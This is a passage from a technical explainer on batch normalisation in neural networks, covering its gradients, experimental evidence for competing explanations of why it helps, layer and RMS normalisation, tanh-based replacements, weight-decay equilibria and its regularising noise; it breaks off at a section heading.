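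$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial z_i}=\frac{\gamma}{\sqrt v}\Big(g_i-\overline{g}-\hat z_i\,\overline{g\hat z}\Big).$$

Subtracting $\overline g$ removes the part of the gradient that would move all the pre-activations by the same amount. The last term removes the part that would stretch them all away from their mean. Batch normalisation would cancel both changes anyway.

In the mini-batch above, suppose $\gamma=1$ and the loss depends only on the output for the first example, so that $g=(1,0,0,0)$. The gradients for the four pre-activations are then 0.13, −0.18, −0.04 and 0.09. These sum to zero, so a bias added before the normalisation would have zero gradient and could not drift. The other three examples also have gradients, because their pre-activations affect the mean and variance used to normalise the first.

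### A sigmoid network on ImageNet

In 2015 Ioffe and Szegedy tested batch normalisation on a version of Inception, a deep convolutional network with 13.6 million parameters. They trained it to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes.

| Activation function | Batch normalisation | Initial learning rate | Steps to reach 72.2% | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | No | 0.0015 | 31.0 million | 72.2% |
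| ReLU | Yes | 0.0015 | 13.3 million | 72.7% |
| ReLU | Yes, with other changes | 0.0075 | 2.1 million | 73.0% |
| ReLU | Yes, with other changes | 0.045 | 2.7 million | 74.8% |
| Sigmoid | No | – | – | 0.1% |
| Sigmoid | Yes, with other changes | 0.0075 | – | 69.8% |

The sigmoid network without batch normalisation never did better than guessing, while the one with it came within about 3 points of a ReLU network trained the same way. The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of batch normalisation, because the "other changes" included removing dropout, weakening the penalty on the weights and shuffling the examples more thoroughly. These are unlikely to explain a difference of almost 70 points, and a higher learning rate on its own would probably have made training worse. When Ioffe and Szegedy raised the rate fivefold for the ReLU network without batch normalisation, its parameters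 grew beyond the largest number the computer could represent.

It is less certain that batch normalisation helped by preventing saturation, because Ioffe and Szegedy published no activations for the ImageNet networks. Batch normalisation enlarges signals that have shrunk and subtracts their mean, so it may have helped by making up for the sigmoid's low slope at zero and positive average output, as Xu, Huang and Li's rescaled sigmoid does.

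### Shifting inputs

Ioffe and Szegedy attributed the benefit of batch normalisation to reducing internal covariate shift, their term for the change in the distribution of a layer's inputs as training changes the layers below it. This shift forces the higher layers to keep adapting and can push sigmoid units into saturation. In 2015 they followed one typical unit in a small sigmoid network trained on MNIST. The distribution of its pre-activations changed considerably during training without batch normalisation and was much more stable with it. The normalised network was also more accurate, but this does not establish that stability was the reason.

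Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, tested the explanation by restoring the shift. They trained VGG, a convolutional network without shortcut connections, on CIFAR-10. After each batch normalisation layer, they added random noise to the activations, with a mean and variance that changed at every step. This made the inputs to each layer less stable than in a network without batch normalisation.

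The noisy network still trained almost as well as the one with ordinary batch normalisation, and clearly better than the one without it. The same amount of noise stopped the network without batch normalisation from learning.

They also measured the shift in a way more closely related to training. For each layer, they computed the gradient before and after updating all the layers below it. If batch normalisation reduced the shift, the two gradients should have been more alike. In VGG, the gradients differed about as much with batch normalisation as without it, or more. In a 25-layer network without activation functions, the gradients hardly changed without batch normalisation, but with it the gradients before and after the update were almost uncorrelated, even though the normalised network trained much better.

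This is strong evidence against the original explanation, but keeping activations in range may still matter. The constants that set the mean and spread of the noise were 0.5 and 1.25, while normalised activations have a standard deviation of 1. The noise therefore made the distributions unstable without making the activations very large.

### A smoother loss

Santurkar and colleagues proposed instead that batch normalisation makes the loss smoother, so that the gradient at one point is still a good guide further away. In 2018 they moved the weights of their VGG networks various distances along the gradient and recomputed the gradient at each point. Early in training, the gradient changed almost a hundred times less with batch normalisation, and the loss also varied less. A smoother loss lets an optimiser take larger steps without overshooting.

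Part of this effect follows from the gradient formula. Squaring the gradients for the pre-activations and adding them up gives

$$\sum_i\Big(\frac{\partial C}{\partial z_i}\Big)^2=\frac{\gamma^2}{v}\Big(\sum_i g_i^2-m\,\overline{g}^{\,2}-m\,\overline{g\hat z}^{\,2}\Big).$$

In the example with four pre-activations, the bracket is 1 − 0.25 − 0.45 = 0.30, and dividing by the variance of 5 gives 0.06. Santurkar and colleagues prove a bound of the same form that compares a network with and without a batch normalisation layer. The subtracted terms can only reduce the gradient. The factor $\gamma^2/v$ also reduces it if the variance $v$ is large, as they found it tends to be in practice, but increases it if $v$ is below $\gamma^2$. Their theorem covers a single added layer, not the effect of multiplying many such factors.

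They also tested subtracting the mean and dividing by the average absolute value or the largest value, which does not fix the variance. The distributions shifted more than in a network without normalisation, but the loss was again smoother and training improved about as much as with batch normalisation.

### Activations that explode with depth

Bjorck, Gomes and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Batch Normalization*, used batch normalisation to train a 110-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 at a learning rate of 0.1 for 165 epochs. Without it, they had to lower the rate to 0.0001 and train for about 2,400 epochs, because higher rates made the loss diverge within the first few mini-batches.

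In one experiment, researchers found the exact update at which the loss of a mini-batch rose above 1,000, a level from which no network recovered. They then applied this update in small steps and measured the mean and variance of the activations in layers 8, 44 and 80. Both grew with depth and were orders of magnitude larger in the later layers than in the earlier ones. A large update thus changes every layer a little, and the changes compound with depth. Batch normalisation limits this growth by returning each layer's signals to a standard range before they reach the next layer.

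Without batch normalisation, the means and variances of the activations rose almost exponentially from layer to layer even before training, and the largest outputs reached about 100. A small relative increase per block is enough to cause this, since raising the variance by 10 per cent in each of the network's 54 blocks would raise it about 170-fold.

Large outputs also distort the first gradients. At the start of training, the network without batch normalisation assigned nearly every image to the same class. The gradients from almost all images therefore lowered that class's score, so they added up instead of cancelling. In a layer halfway up, the gradients were almost a hundred times larger than in the normalised network. The learning rate had to be small enough to handle the large gradients from this shared error, which made it too small to learn the differences between images.

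In 2018 Bjorck and colleagues also varied the network and the normalisation, and looked for learning rates at which each version could train.

| Layers | Normalisation | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | None | 0.0001 |
| 110 | None, after one epoch at 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| 56 | None | 0.01 |
| 32 | None | 0.1 |
| 110 | Subtracting the mean only | 0.003 |
| 110 | Dividing by the standard deviation only | 0.01 |
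| 110 | Batch normalisation after the last block only | 0.03 |
| 110 | New mean and variance every other mini-batch | 0.01 |
| 110 | Full batch normalisation | 0.1 |

These comparisons support the explanation better than measurements of a diverging network do, because large activations and a large loss would occur together in such a network whatever the cause. Shallower networks tolerated higher learning rates, since growth has fewer layers in which to build up. Reusing old statistics on every second mini-batch lowered the workable learning rate tenfold, as expected if the correction has to follow each update immediately. A single normalisation layer after the last block gave about two thirds of the full accuracy improvement, so much of the benefit came from controlling the size of the final output.

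With full batch normalisation, training did not diverge even at a learning rate of 3. The higher learning rates seem to account for most of the gain in test accuracy, because batch normalisation improved accuracy only a little when both networks used the same low rate.

Bjorck and colleagues' account fits the noise experiment, in which the activations were unstable but not large. It is also compatible with the smoother-loss account, since if a slightly larger step makes a network's activations explode, its loss changes abruptly. The two accounts describe much the same effect.

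### Gradients that explode at the start of training

Batch normalisation keeps activations in range, but it can make gradients grow during backpropagation. Ioffe and Szegedy had conjectured that it would keep gradients about the same size from layer to layer. In *A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization* (2019), Yang, Pennington and colleagues proved that gradients instead grow exponentially towards the lower layers in very wide, fully connected networks with random initial weights and no shortcut connections. This happens whatever the variance of the initial weights and for practically any common activation function.

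For ReLU and large mini-batches, we can calculate the growth rate from the factor $\gamma^2/v$. Suppose $\gamma=1$, $\beta=0$ and the weights into a layer with $n$ inputs have variance $1/n$. After normalisation, a pre-activation has mean 0 and variance 1. ReLU turns it into an activation with a mean square of 0.5 and a mean of 0.399.

The next layer's pre-activations therefore also have a mean square of 0.5. But because the activations have a positive mean, $0.399^2=0.159$ of this comes from an offset that is the same for every example in the mini-batch. Batch normalisation subtracts this offset, leaving a variance of $v=0.341$.

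On the way back, ReLU blocks the error for half of the examples, which halves its mean square, while dividing by $\sqrt v$ multiplies it by $1/0.341$. Each layer therefore multiplies the squared gradient by

$$\frac{0.5}{0.341}=\frac{\pi}{\pi-1}\approx1.467.$$

Over 50 layers, the gradient norm grows about 14,000-fold. Larger initial weights do not reduce this growth, because they increase $v$ and the backpropagated error by the same factor. Without an activation function, no signal is lost in the forward pass, and the growth factor per layer approaches 1 for large mini-batches.

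In 2019 Yang and colleagues tried to train ReLU networks of this kind on MNIST and could not train those with more than about 50 layers at any batch size. Networks with 10 to 50 layers did train, although their gradients also exploded at first. The first step made the weights of the lower layers very large, and because larger weights receive smaller gradients under batch normalisation, the gradients evened out after that step. In deeper networks, the weights of the lowest layers grew so large that their gradients became tiny and the layers hardly changed afterwards.

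The theory assumes infinitely wide layers, but *On Bridging the Gap between Mean Field and Finite Width* (2022) finds that such predictions are very accurate for batch-normalised networks of finite width. Meterez, Immer and colleagues later found an exception. In *Towards Training Without Depth Limits* (2023), they proved that gradients stay bounded at any depth if the initial weight matrices are orthogonal, meaning they rotate or reflect a signal without stretching it.

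Meterez and colleagues' proof that batch normalisation can avoid exploding gradients requires linear activation functions, a slightly simplified form of batch normalisation, and mini-batches with as many examples as a layer has units, all linearly independent. When a mini-batch contained repeated images, the gradients exploded again. In experiments, the researchers also avoided the explosion with some non-linear activation functions by adjusting the functions' shape.

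These results are consistent with those of Bjorck and colleagues, whose residual networks had shortcuts that let the error bypass the normalisation layers. Batch normalisation can therefore make a very deep network easier to train if it has shortcuts and harder to train if it does not.

### Layer and RMS normalisation

Most current models, transformers in particular, use layer normalisation or root mean square (RMS) normalisation instead. Batch normalisation works on one unit's values across examples, whereas layer normalisation works on the values of all the units in a layer for a single example, or for a single token in a transformer. If 6, 8, 10 and 12 were the activations of four units for one token, layer normalisation would also turn them into −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34.

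RMS normalisation divides by the root mean square without first subtracting the mean. The root mean square is 9.27 in the example, so the four values become 0.65, 0.86, 1.08 and 1.29. Neither method uses other examples in the batch, so both work the same way in training and at test time, and with any batch size. *Transformers without Normalization* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists LLaMA, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek among the language models that use RMS normalisation.

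Layer normalisation constrains individual units less than batch normalisation does. It fixes the spread across a layer, so one unit can have an extreme value on every example as long as the others are small. With 4,096 units, a single normalised value can be as large as 64. Transformers also have fewer normalisation layers than classic convolutional networks. They usually normalise the input to a block, and the weights that follow can enlarge the signal again before it reaches an activation function.

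### A scaled tanh instead of normalisation

Zhu and colleagues examined how layer normalisation changes activations in trained transformers for images and speech. Layer normalisation is a linear function for a single token, but its slope differs between tokens. When they plotted a deeper layer's outputs against its inputs for many tokens, the points formed an S-shaped curve much like tanh. About 99 per cent of the points lay on the nearly straight middle part, and the layer squashed the few extreme values.

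They therefore replaced each normalisation layer with the function

$$\mathrm{DyT}(x)=\gamma\tanh(\alpha x)+\beta,$$

where a single learned number $\alpha$ scales all the inputs of the layer. The function, Dynamic Tanh, computes no means or variances. *On the Mathematical Relationship Between Layer Normalization and Dynamic Activation Functions* (2025) derives it from RMS normalisation.

*Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) then compared many functions of similar shape. The best was Derf, which uses the error function erf, another S-shaped curve, and adds a learned shift to the input. The table compares both replacements with the models' usual normalisation. ViT-B and ViT-L are image transformers.

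| Model | Measure | Layer or RMS normalisation | Dynamic Tanh | Derf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | ImageNet accuracy | 82.3% | 82.5% | 82.8% |
| ViT-L | ImageNet accuracy | 83.1% | 83.6% | 83.8% |
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | Validation loss | 2.94 | 2.97 | 2.94 |
| LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | Training loss | 1.59 | 1.60 | – |
| LLaMA, 70 billion parameters | Training loss | 1.45 | 1.45 | – |

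The language models needed more adjustment than the image models. For LLaMA, Zhu and colleagues had to tune the starting value of $\alpha$, with smaller values for wider models, and add a learned scale after the first layer.

These results suggest that a transformer can train without fixed means and variances as long as something limits its activations. When Zhu and colleagues removed the tanh and kept only the learned scale, ViT-B reached 61 per cent accuracy and then diverged. Chen and colleagues found the same for a linear function, but one clipped at −1 and 1 reached about 82 per cent. Unbounded functions also worked if they grew slowly enough, and the fastest-growing one that still trained was $\log(x^2+1)$.

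The function also had to respond to small inputs and be centred on zero. Widening the flat region around zero, or shifting the function's output up or down, lowered accuracy and eventually stopped training.

A saturating function can thus replace the normalisation layer that was meant to prevent saturation. This probably works partly because few values reach the flat parts of the tanh. The shortcut connections in these transformers also carry gradients around the tanh, so gradients still reach the layers below when a value saturates.

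Controlling the activations only at the start of training was not enough. Fixup and SkipInit, which rely on careful initial weights, reached 77.2 and 74.1 per cent with ViT-B. A method that controls the spectral norm of the weights throughout training reached 82.5 per cent, so limiting the weights can have much of the effect of limiting the activations.

Chen and colleagues also found that all ten models they tested had a higher training loss with either replacement than with normalisation, although Derf did as well or better on new data. They suggest that a fixed function limits overfitting because it cannot adapt to the activations as normalisation does. If so, normalisation still helps a model fit its training data, even where it is no longer needed for stable training.

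Replacing batch normalisation with Dynamic Tanh made older convolutional networks less accurate on ImageNet. Accuracy fell from 76.2 to 68.9 per cent for ResNet-50 and from 72.7 to 71.0 per cent for VGG19. Zhu and colleagues suspect this is because these networks have a normalisation layer after every layer of weights, while transformers have one for every several layers. However, they kept the training settings chosen for batch normalisation, so better settings might narrow the gap.

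## What batch normalisation does to weight growth

Batch normalisation keeps a unit's normalised pre-activations in range however large its weights become, but it does not stop the weights from growing. Under plain gradient descent, every step increases the norm of the unit's weight vector, and the vector changes direction more slowly as its norm grows. Learning can slow almost to a halt unless weight decay or another method limits the norm.

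### Scale invariance

Suppose we double all the weights entering a unit. Pre-activations of 6, 8, 10 and 12 become 12, 16, 20 and 24. Their mean and standard deviation double too, so the normalised values are still −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The same holds for any positive factor $c$, so the loss as a function of these weights satisfies

$$C(cw)=C(w).$$

Weights with this property are scale-invariant, meaning that only their direction affects the output. The constant $\epsilon$ in batch normalisation makes the invariance slightly inexact, but this matters only if the pre-activations have tiny variance.

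Two facts about the gradient $\nabla C$ follow, as Arora, Li and Lyu (2018), in *Theoretical Analysis of Auto Rate-Tuning by Batch Normalization*, show. Differentiating the equation with respect to $c$ and setting $c=1$ gives

$$w\cdot\nabla C(w)=0,$$

so the gradient is at right angles to the weights. Differentiating with respect to $w$ instead gives

$$\nabla C(cw)=\frac1c\,\nabla C(w),$$

so doubling the weights halves the gradient. A change of fixed length turns a long vector through a smaller angle than a short one, and only the angle affects the loss.

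### Growth without weight decay

Let $g$ be the length of the gradient when the weights have norm 1. At norm $\lVert w\rVert$ the gradient has length $g/\lVert w\rVert$, and a gradient step has length $\eta g/\lVert w\rVert$. Because the step is at right angles to the weights, Pythagoras' theorem gives

$$\lVert w_{t+1}\rVert^2=\lVert w_t\rVert^2+\frac{\eta^2g^2}{\lVert w_t\rVert^2}.$$

The step rotates the weight vector by about $\eta g/\lVert w\rVert^2$, which is the step's length divided by the norm of the weights. How fast the vector's direction changes therefore depends on the effective learning rate, $\eta/\lVert w\rVert^2$.

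Take a learning rate of 0.1, a starting norm of 1 and $g=1$ throughout. If we treat the steps as continuous, the fourth power of the norm grows steadily:

$$\lVert w\rVert^4=1+2\eta^2g^2t=1+0.02\,t.$$

After 1,000,000 steps the norm is 11.9, and the effective learning rate has fallen from 0.1 to 0.0007. In real training $g$ varies, but differences between mini-batches usually keep it above zero even when the average gradient is small.

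Like the square-root growth in T5, this growth does not depend on correct answers, but it is slower because the steps get shorter as the norm rises. Adam's steps stay about the same length, so the same reasoning gives growth like $\sqrt t$.

The growth can correct a learning rate that is too high. With a rate of 10 instead of 0.1, the first step raises the norm from 1 to about 10, which cuts the effective learning rate from 10 to 0.1. Arora, Li and Lyu prove that gradient descent approaches a point with zero gradient for any fixed learning rate on the scale-invariant weights. Their bound on the size of the gradient after $T$ steps is proportional to $1/\sqrt T$, which matches the best bound for well-tuned rates. The proof assumes a smooth network, which excludes ReLU, and a suitable learning rate for the other parameters. In their 2018 experiments, the best test accuracy still required tuning.

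### The equilibrium with weight decay

Weight decay pulls the weights inwards while the gradient steps push them outwards. In this section $\lambda$ is defined so that decay multiplies the weights by $1-\eta\lambda$ at each step, which corresponds to a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$. The squared norm then changes as follows:

$$\lVert w_{t+1}\rVert^2=(1-\eta\lambda)^2\lVert w_t\rVert^2+\frac{\eta^2g^2}{\lVert w_t\rVert^2}.$$

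For small $\eta\lambda$, decay removes about $2\eta\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$ per step. Setting this equal to the gain from the gradient gives the equilibrium:

$$\lVert w\rVert^4=\frac{\eta g^2}{2\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda=0.0005$ and the other values as before, the fourth power is 100, the norm is 3.2 and the effective learning rate is 0.01.

| Steps | Norm without decay | Effective learning rate | Norm with decay | Effective learning rate |
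|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 0.022 | 2.1 | 0.023 |
| 10,000 | 3.8 | 0.0071 | 3.1 | 0.011 |
| 100,000 | 6.7 | 0.0022 | 3.2 | 0.010 |
| 1,000,000 | 11.9 | 0.0007 | 3.2 | 0.010 |

Decay makes hardly any difference over the first 1,000 steps, but after a million steps the weights with decay turn 14 times as fast as those without it. Sadrtdinov, Lobacheva and colleagues (2025), in *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics*, derive the same fourth-power law for gradients with random noise of equal strength in all directions. In their law, the total variance of the noise replaces $g^2$.

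At equilibrium the weights turn by $\sqrt{2\eta\lambda}$ radians per step, whatever the size of the gradient. *Online Normalization for Training Neural Networks* (2019) gives the same expression. In the example the angle is 0.01 radians, or about 0.6 degrees. Quadrupling either the learning rate or the weight decay doubles the angle.

The balance takes time to adjust. If the learning rate drops from 0.1 to 0.01, the norm is still 3.2 at first, so the effective learning rate falls tenfold too, to 0.001. Over tens of thousands of steps, the norm then shrinks towards 1.8 and the effective rate recovers to 0.003. The gradient grows as the norm shrinks. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) reports this late in the training of a 1.2-billion-parameter language model, as the learning rate fell.

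### Weight decay as control of the learning speed

A penalty on large weights normally favours some functions over others, but it has no such effect on scale-invariant weights, because halving them cuts the penalty to a quarter without changing the function. Van Laarhoven (2017) concluded from this, in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*, that weight decay on such weights sets the effective learning rate rather than making the function simpler. Less decay lets the weights grow larger, which slows learning.

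In 2017 van Laarhoven tested this on CIFAR-10 with a network of four convolutional layers. Where training ran long enough, the norm of the first layer roughly followed the fourth root of $\eta/\lambda$. The best learning rate was inversely proportional to $\lambda$, as we would expect if the product $\eta\lambda$ sets the speed. (The paper prints the equilibrium rate as $\sqrt{\eta/\lambda}$, but its formulas give $\sqrt{\eta\lambda}$.) When van Laarhoven rescaled the weights to norm 1 after every step, $\lambda$ hardly affected the test error unless $\lambda$ was very large.

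If decay works only through the effective learning rate, a network without decay should do as well once it has the same effective rate. Hoffer, Banner and colleagues (2018), in *Norm matters*, tried this with an 11-layer VGG network on CIFAR-10. They trained it without decay but multiplied the learning rate of each channel by

$$\frac{\lVert w\rVert^2}{\lVert w_{\text{decay}}\rVert^2},$$

where $w_{\text{decay}}$ is the same channel's weight vector in a run with decay. Test accuracy was similar to that of the run with decay throughout training. They also kept the learning rate constant and multiplied the norms by $\sqrt{10}$ wherever the original schedule cut the rate tenfold. This gave similar accuracy too.

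*Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2018) measured how much weight decay helps networks with batch normalisation. The table gives the paper's test accuracies for stochastic gradient descent on randomly cropped and flipped images.

| Data set | Network | Without decay | With decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | VGG16 | 91.7% | 93.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-32 | 93.0% | 95.1% |
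| CIFAR-100 | VGG16 | 68.4% | 73.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-32 | 73.6% | 77.7% |

On CIFAR-100, most of the gain in accuracy came from weight decay on the convolutional layers, where it cannot restrict the function. Decay on the output layer alone had little effect. Without decay, the effective learning rate of the first layer fell tenfold in the first 50 epochs. Zhang and colleagues then trained ResNet-32 without decay, but after each epoch they rescaled each layer to the norm it had in the run with decay. This removed almost all of the difference in accuracy, and adding decay to the output layer removed the rest.

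Weight decay therefore acts as a regulariser in these networks, since it lowers the test error, but it does so mainly by keeping the effective learning rate high. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a higher rate improves performance on new data by making the updates noisier. Their rescaling experiment is more direct evidence for the role of the learning rate than for this explanation.

A more recent test used AdamW, the version of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the gradient. Because Adam's steps have a nearly constant length, the equilibrium norm is proportional to $\sqrt{\eta/\lambda}$, but the angle per step still depends on $\eta\lambda$. In 2026 Wen and colleagues compared a language model trained with $\eta=0.002$ and $\lambda=0.2$ to one trained with $\eta=0.004$ and $\lambda=0.1$. Both runs have the same $\eta\lambda$, and their training losses were nearly the same.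 The weight norms they measured in one layer were about twice as large in the second run, which matches the formula.

### Parameters that can still grow

The output layer usually has no batch normalisation after it, so doubling its weights still doubles the scores. Once the network classifies every training example correctly, increasing these weights lowers the cross-entropy loss, as it does in a network without normalisation.

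The scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$ are not normalised. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (Kohler, Daneshmand and colleagues, 2018) describes batch normalisation as splitting a weight vector into a direction, set by $w$, and a length, set by $\gamma$.

Besides saturating sigmoid units, a large $\gamma$ can make the final scores larger, depending on the layers that follow. In a ReLU network without shortcuts, multiplying all of a hidden layer's $\gamma$ and $\beta$ values by the same positive number scales its activations equally, and the next batch normalisation cancels the change. No batch normalisation follows the last hidden layer, so doubling its $\gamma$ and $\beta$ together with the output weights makes the scores four times as large, apart from any output bias. In residual networks, shortcuts can also carry the scale of earlier layers to the output. *Four Things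 Everyone Should Know to Improve Batch Normalization* (2019) notes that decay on $\gamma$ and $\beta$ can have a regularising effect if their scale can reach the output.

Zhou, Sun and Zhong (2021), in *FixNorm*, found that growth at the output can lower accuracy. They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet and rescaled its convolutional weights to their initial overall norm after every step. With the learning rate tuned for both, this network with weight decay only on the output layer was as accurate as one with decay everywhere. They then also fixed the norm of the output weights, but multiplied the scores by a learned number without decay. This number kept growing and accuracy was clearly lower, but capping the number removed the difference.

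Their explanation is that when the scores are large, the loss on a correctly classified image soon approaches zero. Training then stops moving the image's features away from the class boundary, so a similar new image may fall on the wrong side. The size of the output layer mattered more here than in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, perhaps because the data set and the form of the output layer differed. The effective learning rate explains how weight decay affects normalised layers, but not all of its effects on the whole network.

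### Too much weight decay

Very strong decay can make training unstable, because the curvature of the loss is inversely proportional to the squared norm of scale-invariant weights. Halving the norm makes the curvature four times as large. Gradient descent becomes unstable when the learning rate times the largest curvature exceeds 2. If that curvature is $\rho$ at norm 1, stability therefore requires

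$$\lVert w\rVert\ge\sqrt{\eta\rho/2}.$$

For $\eta=0.1$ and $\rho=20$, the norm has to stay above 1.

Li, Zhou and Xu (*Weight-norm Criticality*, 2026) derived this limit and varied the decay in fully connected tanh networks on MNIST. Stronger decay led to larger sudden jumps in the training loss in networks with batch or layer normalisation, but the same networks without normalisation showed no such jumps. In the normalised networks, pronounced jumps occurred when the norm of the first layer stayed below a similar limit, based on the curvature along the gradient.

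### Fixing the norm directly

Ordinary weight decay lets the norm drift as the learning rate changes. If updates have a constant length $U$ before the learning rate multiplies them, and decay removes a fraction $\varphi$ of the weights per step, the equilibrium without momentum is

$$\lVert w\rVert^2=\frac{\eta^2U^2}{2\varphi}.$$

With the usual $\varphi=\eta\lambda$, the norm falls as the learning rate falls. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) makes $\varphi$ proportional to $\eta^2$ instead, so the learning rate cancels. In its experiments, the norm then stayed nearly constant, whereas with the usual decay it fell about 60 per cent from its peak.

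Projection holds the norm exactly constant by rescaling the weights after an update. One such method, normalise-and-project, periodically returns each layer to its initial norm. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2025) include it in *Plasticine*, a software library for networks that must keep learning new tasks. In *Recovering Plasticity of Neural Networks via Soft Weight Rescaling*, Oh, Park and colleagues (2025) move the norm only part of the way back at each step, because the small initial norm may restrict what the network can learn.

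Wen and colleagues' method, Hyperball, fixes the length of the update as well as the norm of the weights. If $R$ is the initial norm of a weight matrix and $u$ is the update from an ordinary optimiser, Hyperball computes

$$\tilde w=w-\eta R\,\frac{u}{\lVert u\rVert},\qquad w\leftarrow R\,\frac{\tilde w}{\lVert\tilde w\rVert}.$$

$\eta$ is then the angle the weights turn through per step, provided the learning rate is small and the updates are nearly at right angles to the weights. Hyperball does not constrain the learned scales of the normalisation layers, so they can still make a signal larger. It also excludes the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens, because their length may carry meaning.

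Wen and colleagues combined Hyperball with Muon, an optimiser that makes its update about equally strong in all the directions it changes. AdamW would have needed 20 to 30 per cent more text to reach the same loss in language models with 1.2 billion parameters. With ordinary weight decay, Muon's advantage over AdamW was only about 10 per cent. The best learning rate changed by a factor of about 1.4 between 4 and 512 layers with Hyperball, compared with 3 to 4 with weight decay.

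*Hyperball May Not Be a Free Lunch* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) attributes most of this advantage to the effective learning rate. With Hyperball, Muon learned more slowly at first but later overtook the version with weight decay. Xiao and colleagues adjusted the learning rate of the weight-decay version at every step so that its weights rotated as fast as they would with Hyperball. Its validation loss then largely followed the Hyperball curve, and the reverse adjustment worked too.

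Because of momentum and Muon's processing, updates are no longer exactly perpendicular to the weights, but in these runs this had only a small direct effect on the angle per step. Lowering the learning rate more aggressively made Hyperball faster early in training but could make the later loss worse, so a good learning-rate schedule is still needed when the norm is fixed.

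## Whether batch normalisation reduces overfitting, alone and with dropout

Batch normalisation often lowers the test error, although its main purpose is to make training faster. One possible reason is that it adds noise, because it normalises each example with the mean and variance of a randomly chosen mini-batch. Another is that it allows higher learning rates, which often give better results on new data. In 2015 Ioffe and Szegedy found the benefit large enough that they could leave out dropout. Combining the two methods can even raise the test error, because the variances that batch normalisation stores during training are wrong once dropout is switched off for testing.

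### Noise from the rest of the mini-batch

An example's normalised value depends on the other examples in its mini-batch. In the mini-batch with pre-activations 6, 8, 10 and 12, the 8 becomes −0.45. If the same example appears with 4, 6 and 10 in the next epoch, the mean is 7 and the variance is still 5, so the 8 becomes 0.45. The later layers therefore receive a slightly different version of each example in every epoch, which makes the examples harder to memorise.

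Ioffe and Szegedy reported a sign of this in 2015. When they shuffled the ImageNet training images more thoroughly, so that the same images no longer always shared a mini-batch, validation accuracy rose by about 1 percentage point.

Kosson, Fan and Jaggi (2023), in *Ghost Noise for Regularizing Deep Neural Networks*, calculated how the noise depends on the batch size. Suppose the pre-activations of a fully connected unit are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The mean $\mu$ and variance $v$ of $m$ of them then follow the distributions

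$$\mu\sim\mathcal N\!\Big(0,\frac1m\Big),\qquad v\sim\frac1m\,\chi^2(m),$$

where $\chi^2(m)$ is the distribution of a sum of $m$ squared standard normal numbers. The mean therefore varies between mini-batches with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt m$. The standard deviation $\sqrt v$, by which batch normalisation divides, varies by about $1/\sqrt{2m}$.

| Examples in the mini-batch | Typical error in the mean | Typical error in the standard deviation |
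|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| 32 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| 128 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| 256 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| 1,024 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

Convolutional layers also average over all positions in each image, but this removes less noise than one might expect. Let $b$ be the share of a channel's variance that comes from differences between whole images, and let each image have $I$ positions. In the simplified model of Kosson and colleagues, the variance of the mean is

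$$\frac{b}{m}+\frac{1-b}{mI}.$$

With 32 images and 28 × 28 positions, the typical error in the mean is 0.006 if $b=0$, but 0.125 if $b=0.5$. The share $b$ and the noise both differ between channels and layers.

### The noise as a penalty on the learned scale

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Regularization in Batch Normalization*, showed that this noise acts like a penalty on the scale $\gamma$. They compared batch normalisation with population normalisation, which uses the mean and variance over the whole training set, so it adds no noise.

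For the noisy mean, the penalty follows from a short calculation. The error in the mean has variance $v/m$. Batch normalisation divides by $\sqrt v$ and multiplies by $\gamma$, which gives an error of variance $\gamma^2/m$ in the value $y$ that enters the activation function. Averaged over many mini-batches, the loss rises by about half its curvature times this variance, or $\tfrac12 C''(y)\,\gamma^2/m$. The noisy variance adds a similar term. For a single layer of ReLU units, Luo and colleagues obtain

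$$\mathbb E[C]\approx C_{\text{pop}}+\zeta\gamma^2,\qquad \zeta=\frac{\bar s}{2m}+\frac{\kappa+2}{8m}\,J.$$

$C_{\text{pop}}$ is the loss under population normalisation, and $\bar s$ is the average of the sigmoid of $y$, which is close to 1 for a strongly active unit. The number $\kappa$ measures how heavy the tails of the pre-activation distribution are and is 0 for a normal distribution. $J$ is the average squared derivative of the loss with respect to $\gamma$. Both terms are proportional to $1/m$. With $\bar s=0.5$, the term from the mean is 0.0078 for 32 examples and 0.00024 for 1,024.

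This penalty acts on $\gamma$, which weight decay on the normalised weights does not control. In 2018, Luo and colleagues added batch normalisation to one layer at a time and found that larger mini-batches led to larger values of $\gamma^2$ and a higher validation loss.

They also took a trained network, merged batch normalisation into its weights and continued training with plain stochastic gradient descent. The weights grew, the training loss fell and the validation loss rose, as we would expect if the noise had been limiting both weight growth and overfitting.

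To test the formula, they trained a linear model with 4,096 inputs on noisy labels. With mini-batches of 32, its test error matched that of a model with normalised weights and the calculated penalty. In an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, increasing the mini-batch from 128 to 1,024 images widened the gap between training and validation loss, even though they raised the learning rate in proportion. Population normalisation with the calculated penalty did better than batch normalisation in that test, and about as well as batch normalisation on a version of ImageNet with 32 by 32 pixel images.

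The penalty has to adapt to the data, however. A constant penalty on $\gamma$ hardly improved results with large mini-batches. The formula is also an approximation. It treats units as independent and, in a deep network, covers the noise from one layer at a time. The curvature of the loss can be negative in a deep network, and the extra term then lowers the loss and favours a larger $\gamma$.

### Adding the noise separately

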